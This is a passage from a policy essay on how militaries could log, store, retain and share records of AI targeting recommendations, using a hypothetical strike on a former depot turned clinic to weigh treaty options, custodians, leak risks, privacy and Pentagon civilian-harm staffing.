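A separate UN process does cover decision support. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain, and states, companies and campaigners met for informal exchanges under it in June 2026. Neither created a duty to log anything, because the resolution is a recommendation and the exchanges were discussions. But the General Assembly can act by majority vote, so no single state could stop it from recommending a list of fields to log.

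### The case for voluntary rules

States that resist a treaty don't usually object to recordkeeping itself. Russia mainly argues that the law of war already governs these weapons, and it also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs, according to JURIST. The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the expert group that its work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. He added that the text's references to human judgment and control set no standard beyond existing law.

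The argument that existing law is enough is weak for logs, because no treaty expressly requires them. A state that sincerely believes it is enough should find it easy to agree to records showing whether its troops obeyed that law.

Secrecy is a better reason for national discretion. The rolling text encourages states to share how they review weapons, but allows for national security and companies' proprietary information. A published list of the sources behind each recommendation could show an enemy what to hide. Britain's 2022 policy states that complete transparency about the workings of every system is neither desirable nor practicable. These concerns support keeping a log's contents secret much more strongly than they support not keeping a log.

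States also fear accepting limits that a rival does not follow. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fits a ban on a useful weapon quite well, but it fits a logging rule less well, because an automatic log costs little and hardly slows a strike. Keeping a log does create a legal disadvantage, since a force records evidence of its own mistakes while a less careful enemy records none. Some governments may well have this in mind but would find it awkward to say so in Geneva.

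Voluntary rules are also quicker to change, but a treaty could put its list of fields in an annex that experts can update, as arms-control treaties often do. Voluntary texts on this subject also haven't improved especially quickly. The Political Declaration repeated the Pentagon's three-year-old development-stage wording, and the Blueprint went only a little further.

### What the ICRC and Human Rights Watch would add

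The ICRC wanted states to keep the July draft's wording as a minimum and turn it into binding law. It reads the traceability clause together with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't anticipate and limit, and sees both as ways of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. On this view, traceability is partly a condition for using the weapon at all, rather than only a tool for investigators. A commander can't predict what the weapon will hit if engineers can't follow how it picks targets.

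The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of what could otherwise go wrong is a civilian bus that troops use temporarily and then return. The harbour building has a similar history if the depot was an ordinary warehouse that the navy had occupied. In that case, the ICRC's rule would have prohibited an autonomous weapon from attacking it, regardless of the log's quality. But the rule would apply only to autonomous weapons, so SiteRank could still have recommended the building to a colonel.

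Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing covers AI in decisions on force and deliberately leaves autonomous weapons to other talks. In it, the organization joins a call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that states require traceability "in all systems". That would make records a condition of use, which none of the international texts above does. A force that couldn't trace SiteRank's recommendations would have to stop using it.

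States that already rely on these systems are very unlikely to agree to a moratorium. The briefing criticises the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts for abstract language, but doesn't itself define traceability. Its more practical proposal is for states to develop common good practice on auditing, reporting and review after an operation. Officials could start on that now with a shared list of log fields.

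Human Rights Watch also argues in the briefing that a force shouldn't be able to create time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. To test that excuse, an investigator would need to know who set the pace and why, which a log of the colonel's 50-second review doesn't show. The record would also need to include the order that set a daily quota of targets, or the deadline on the recommendation and the name of whoever set that deadline.

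### SIPRI's three routes, and "war algorithms"

Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, focus more on where states should make the rules. They say states could include decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. They think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

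After November, the first option looks poor for anyone who wants logs soon. Adding decision support would give the group more to agree on by consensus, and its current mandate runs to the end of 2028. A separate process would take time to set up, but it could begin with a modest step such as recordkeeping. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice, which is a good reason to use the same log format for both. When a strike is disputed, the log may be the best evidence of whether a person really made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann designed their glass boxes to provide the same evidence for remotely controlled weapons.

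Militaries could require records from their suppliers without any international talks. According to UNODA's programme for the March session, a SIPRI report on military procurement treats purchasing as the stage where forces specify how people and machines will work together. A contract could require a company to supply a log with each recommendation and preserve every model version. Allies that buy the same product could ask for the same log, so the company would have to build it only once.

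Academic lawyers had raised the problem before Project Maven existed. In *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016), Dustin Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh of Harvard Law School proposed focusing on the code rather than the weapon. They defined a war algorithm as any algorithm that is written in computer code, works through a constructed system and can operate in relation to armed conflict. SiteRank easily meets this definition, as would the software that checks the age of its database entries. The definition applies whether or not targeting software counts as a weapon system, a question that causes a lot of trouble in Senator Schiff's bill.

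*War-Algorithm Accountability* describes three routes to accountability: state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility, and "scrutiny governance", which includes independent monitoring, codes of conduct and the design of the technology itself. The third would add the most here, because a force could build a recorder into its software without first proving that anybody had broken the law. It would also cover the people who designed and developed the algorithm, so the decision to let users like T-31 weaken a warning could be examined.

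The definition is broad enough to cover an algorithm that plans fuel deliveries, since that also operates in relation to armed conflict. Requiring the same log for that algorithm as for one that recommends buildings to bomb would be excessive. The Harvard report is a framework for thinking about accountability, so a drafter would still have to choose which algorithms to cover and which fields to require. Khachatryan's later proposal for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision is much closer to a rule that a programmer could follow.

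### What states publish about their own logs

The national documents discussed here don't describe how a force actually logs AI recommendations, though another state may publish such a description. The information armed forces make public is usually about speed or who gives approval. British officials presented ASGARD mainly as a way to strike faster. In its account of Lavender, the Israeli military says who must approve a strike, but not what the software saves when they do.

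A state could publish a blank log form without naming a target or an intelligence source. The form would show outsiders whether the force records the age of its data, the warnings on the screen and the recommendations that reviewers reject. Outsiders couldn't tell whether staff filled it in properly, but they could compare the form with what the force had promised under the Political Declaration or at a REAIM summit.

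## Who should hold the records, who may read them, and for how long?

A force could publish its blank log form without letting anyone outside the unit read a completed log. The people who understand a log best are often those it might embarrass, so no single custodian suits every purpose. The safest arrangement is probably for the unit to create the log, a separate military office to keep a full copy, and an outside body to hold only the hashes. Inspectors and legislators would have a right to read particular records on request.

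### Five possible custodians

The table applies the options to the harbour strike.

| Custodian | What it could detect | Cost in secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | The analyst's mistake, quickly, because staff know the case | None | T-31 may control the log |
| A separate military office | T-31's settings change, and similar changes in other units | A second full copy and more cleared staff | It relies on the same minister for money and staff |
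| An inspector general | Broken rules, including in the separate office | Cleared investigators see some files | Slow, and can only recommend changes |
| A parliamentary committee | Misleading briefings, and laws that don't work | Politicians and their staff see some secrets | Few members have the time |
| An outside body with hashes | Altered or deleted entries, once somebody produces the log | Almost none | It can't read anything |

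The unit should never be the only one holding the records. In 2005, the head of the CIA's clandestine service had staff destroy 92 videotapes of interrogations. Prosecutors investigated the destruction for nearly three years and charged nobody for it.

American inspectors general have the clearances to read targeting records. On 11 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle at Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America. A report dated two days later shows the limits of the watchdog's access and authority. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) had studied the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, but its staff couldn't get into the tool that tracked the programme's progress, and officials told them its data was too poor to be worth reviewing. The Pentagon's policy chief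 then rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, and the watchdog can't overrule him.

The inspector general's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and Just Security reports that appointing a successor took nearly a year and raised concerns about the office's political independence. US law also lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though the secretary must explain the decision to Congress.

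A parliamentary committee is further from the chain of command, but it may depend on the agency for access. In 2009, staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee began reading CIA interrogation records on computers in a CIA building. The next year, the agency removed more than 900 documents or pages it had already provided, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein. A list of file hashes held outside the agency would have shown which files were missing.

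A committee could ask for a random sample of strike logs, since it could not read all 13,000. If 5% of the logs had a serious fault, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty log.

### Stolen logs

An enemy who stole a targeting log could learn how a force gets its information. The harbour record includes an intercepted transmission 400 metres from the building. If the radio's owner saw that entry, they would stop using the radio and might also start looking for informants.

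The best evidence on the harm leaked records can do comes from 2010, when WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of American field reports from Afghanistan and Iraq. Some named Afghans who had helped coalition forces. At the leaker's trial in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review said he knew of no specific case of someone killed because of the release. This is only modestly reassuring, because such a killing would be hard to trace and a frightened source may stop talking. The Iraq reports also revealed about 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had previously made public, according to an estimate by the monitoring group Iraq Body Count.

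It makes sense to store less in any one place. The log could say "source 17, report of 10 May" and leave the source's identity in a separate system with fewer readers. A laptop near the front could keep only its recent entries and send the rest to the rear. Most of the underlying data already exists in a system like Maven, so the main extra danger is that a log gathers everything about a target into one file. That danger justifies strict limits on access, but it isn't a reason to have no log, since the enemy could still steal the original data.

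### Cautious commanders and unlogged channels

An automatic log requires no extra approval, which matters because some officers worry that scrutiny leads to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. His complaint is about the rule at the time, which required a four-star general to approve every bomb.

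Caution can also be right. In the same article, the retired general Houston Cantwell recalls escorting an Army convoy in 2010 that came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. He says the rules would have let him bomb the buildings, but he held back because civilians were nearby, and a gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. A log might encourage more decisions like his and more missed chances like Deptula's. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in a targeting cell.

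A randomised trial of body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., found no detectable effect on how often they used force or drew complaints. This is some evidence that people get used to being recorded, but the comparison is rough because few police decisions resemble approving an air strike.

The evidence that people move to unlogged channels is stronger. American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 because staff did business on messaging apps the firms didn't record. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat with disappearing messages. The public found out because somebody had added the editor of The Atlantic by mistake. The inspector general's investigation had to rely partly on the magazine's copy of the messages.

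Even if targeting software refused to send out unlogged targets, officers could decide on a target by phone and then click "approve", and the log would show only the click. Punishing people for deciding off the record would help a little, but investigators would first have to learn about the call.

### Operators who incriminate themselves

American law protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the protection is much weaker for records that the law requires them to keep. In 1948, the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a fruit wholesaler's sales records against him because the law required him to keep them. Prosecutors should be able to use records of an operator's clicks and their times even more easily, because the software records them and the operator makes no statement.

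Typed reasons are more difficult. When Colonel C-03 types why he is approving the target, he is answering an ordinary question about his work. Being asked three days later why he didn't check the date is much closer to an interrogation, and military law requires a warning before anyone questions a suspect. No court seems to have ruled on a form like this. Once a careful force suspected civilian harm, it would therefore turn off the software's requests for explanations and leave further questions to investigators.

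Operators would also have less reason to fear the log if they could see their own entries and use them in their defence.

### Files on civilians

A log of target recommendations includes records on people who were never legitimate targets. Palantir sees potential for adding phone-location data and social media to its checks for civilians near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The checks are meant to protect those civilians, but a log that copied every input would also record where they had been. The digital-rights group EFF says the Defense Department already buys vast amounts of personal data, including people's locations and web browsing.

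Just Security warns that errors in military AI could lead to detention or restrictions on movement as well as attacks. Suppose a model gives a man a score of 0.62 as a suspected militant and a reviewer rejects the recommendation. If the score stays on file, an officer at a checkpoint may see it years later and not know about the rejection.

Such data also leaks. In 2022, German researchers bought a used American military scanner on eBay for $68. Its memory card still held the names, fingerprints and iris scans of more than 2,600 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

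After-action reviewers need the rejected recommendations but usually don't need the names in them. After two years, say, the force could delete each person's identity and exact locations from these records, and keep the score, the model version, the kinds of source and the reason for rejection. It should also forbid analysts from searching the archive for new targets. Small groups can remain identifiable even without names, so these steps would only partly protect the people in the archive.

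The force could delete a record without breaking the hashes, because the custodian would keep the old hash as proof that the record existed. The force would also have to delete any random number hashed with the record, so that nobody could test guesses about the record's contents.

### Who keeps the prompts?

When a commercial model helps to recommend a target, part of the record may be held outside the military. Claude reached Pentagon users through Palantir and other partner platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In an arrangement like this, the military, the platform company, the model's developer and the company that runs the servers could each hold part of the record.

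The clearest public account of who can see which records comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt and that Anthropic can't access those scores. It also says that Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, and that the company's usage policy limits that use only by contract. An investigator who asked Anthropic for the prompts behind a strike would therefore probably get nothing. The military, Palantir or the server company would presumably have the scores and any saved prompts.

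*A Tale of Three Contracts*, an earlier account by the commentator thezvi, describes Anthropic's engineers monitoring queries while they helped to set up the system. The court's version deserves more weight because neither side disputed it, although the word "direct" may not rule out that engineers saw some queries with the customer's permission.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. It says that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and cleared OpenAI staff involved, and that this lets the company check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Software that classifies prompts has to process them, so OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic to keep a record. The contract language it published has no clause about saving prompts and outputs or giving them to investigators, but OpenAI published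 only the language it considered relevant, so the full contract may well contain one.

Hegseth's January 2026 instruction that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" also doesn't specify who must be able to show what the military did with a model, because it covers only what the military may do with one.

Because of this confusion, Anthropic may already have had to ask another company whether its model was used in a military operation. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Anthropic flatly denied this.

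Splitting a record among several organizations makes it more likely that part of it will be lost. Suppose the military, the platform company, the model company and the server company each hold an essential part of the record of one recommendation. If each has a 95% chance of still having its part after ten years, independently of the others, the chance of recovering the whole record is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Different retention periods are a bigger problem. If one company deletes its part after 30 days, the complete record lasts only 30 days, even if the other three organizations keep their parts for longer.

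A contract could prevent most of this by requiring every company's software to record the same ID for each recommendation, and requiring the companies to send their parts of the record to the military's log within, say, a day. The model itself would then be the main thing the companies could still lose or delete.

### Recommendations from an ally

Suppose one country runs SiteRank and passes the harbour recommendation to an ally, whose aircraft bomb the building. The ally has the approval and the strike log, while the first country has the model version, the settings and the 2018 database entry. The ally's investigators might find only "naval supply depot, reported by partner". The Dutch had much the same problem after Hawija.

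The sender could attach a few harmless facts: the recommendation's ID, the model version, the hash of the full record, and the age of the oldest source behind the label. An age of "eight years" reveals nothing about how the sender collects intelligence, and it might have made the ally's officers look again. The two governments should also agree in advance to keep their halves of the record for the same period and to answer each other's inquiries, because without an agreement the request will arrive when the sender has the most reason to refuse it.

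The United States has lost some of its capacity to help allies prevent and respond to civilian harm. By November 2024, the Pentagon's policy office, the Joint Staff and most of the major commands had hired officers for this work, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, but the Pentagon has since cut or reassigned many of its civilian-harm staff. In September 2026, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians, in a group that the United States had co-founded. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended. According to Just Security, the rules on transferring military AI to other countries remain largely unclear, so a buyer of an American targeting system may not have to keep logs.

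### How long to keep them

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for targeting. Under such a rule, the Minab logs could have been deleted at the end of August 2026, while the military's findings were still unpublished. The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha strike only about seven years after it happened.

Criminal cases can take much longer. British soldiers shot dead 13 people in Londonderry on Bloody Sunday in January 1972. In 2025, a Belfast court tried one of the soldiers for murder and acquitted him. The prosecution had to rely heavily on 1972 statements by two of his colleagues, which the judge found unreliable. The defence ministry had also disposed of most of the rifles.

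Classification rules set another minimum for how long to keep the logs. American agencies must normally declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions such as the identities of human sources. If the military deleted its logs after ten years, none would be left to declassify for historians.

The periods below are a rough proposal and don't come from any existing rule.

| Record | Minimum period | Reason |
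|---|---|---|
| Text of the log for a struck target | 75 years | An analyst aged 20 could still face trial at 95 |
| Images, video and the model file behind it | 25 years, or 75 after an allegation of civilian harm | Investigators need them for replay, but they take much more space |
| Rejected recommendation of a building | 5 years | Long enough to measure errors across several versions |
| Rejected recommendation of a person | 2 years, then remove the identity | Privacy |
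| The outside body's hashes | Indefinitely | They take almost no space |

The records are small enough to store for even the longest period. At 50 kilobytes per recommendation and 1,000 recommendations a day, 75 years of continuous war would produce about 1.4 terabytes of text. Someone would still have to copy the files to new equipment every few years and maintain software that can open them, which armies may find harder than buying the disks.

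### What outsiders can get today

An injured family can report what happened, but it has no right to see a log, and any payment to it is voluntary. US law requires the Pentagon to provide a public way to submit allegations of civilian casualties. But after American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send its evidence to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way of handling it, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon redirected Airwars to a civilian-protection centre that had lost most of its staff.

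A journalist or the family can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't require American citizenship. But agencies can withhold properly classified material, which would include most of a targeting log. A newspaper can sue, as The New York Times did for the records of the Kabul strike, and still receive redacted pages more than a year after the event.

The Pentagon also publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the total for 2025, which excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. More than 140 of the 153 acknowledged deaths occurred in the two Yemen strikes that Airwars highlighted. The count doesn't show which strikes involved AI.

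Legislators can ask for classified briefings, but a member without a committee majority usually can't force an answer. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he would push for briefings on AI in the Iran strikes. When senators raised the subject, Hegseth replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. His reply left out how long the humans took and what they saw. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what members should ask.

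A declassified summary could tell all three much more without revealing a source. For the harbour strike, it might read:

> On 12 May 2026, our aircraft destroyed a building that we believed was a naval supply depot. It had been a clinic since 2021. An AI system proposed it as a target, ranking it 7th of 212. The label "depot" came from a database entry that nobody had checked since March 2018. The software did not warn that the entry was old, because a user had raised the age that triggers a warning from 2 years to 10 on the previous day. An analyst had the recommendation open for 45 seconds and an officer for 50, and neither opened the page that showed when the entry was last checked.

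The summary leaves out the radio intercept, the names, and the threshold that decides which buildings the model proposes. An enemy would learn that the force's database was out of date, which it could already have guessed from the bombing of a clinic. The family would still want to know how many people died and what will happen to those responsible, which they can't learn from the log.

### Who is left to read the logs

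The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023, would be an obvious place for the separate office, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. At Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, the civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper.

The Pentagon also abandoned the database that would have made targeting logs useful to these people. It would have held reports of civilian harm in a standard format, and was on track for first use on 1 October 2025 until the Army stopped paying for it. With it, a clerk could take a report of a bombed school and search the strike logs for that place and date. In May 2026, Cooper said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) notes that the military could have used the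 database to do this. Cooper also said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation, after a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions.

More logs would not help much with so few people to read them. If the one remaining person at Central Command spent ten minutes on the log for each of the 13,000 targets in Iran, reading them all would take about 271 eight-hour days, more than a working year. Ten people could finish in under six weeks.

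Software could do some of the reading. The centre has built an AI assistant that analyses data about civilians near an operation, and in one Army exercise it cut assessment time by 97%. A similar tool might search thousands of logs for old database entries or ten-second reviews. But the 97% figure does not measure accuracy, and people can rely too much on this tool as well.

Hegseth cut the civilian-harm programme against the advice of senior officers, but the reaction may lead him to restore part of it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. New staff would also need permission to open the files. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon won't let the centre investigate major incidents such as Minab, and one of them thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.
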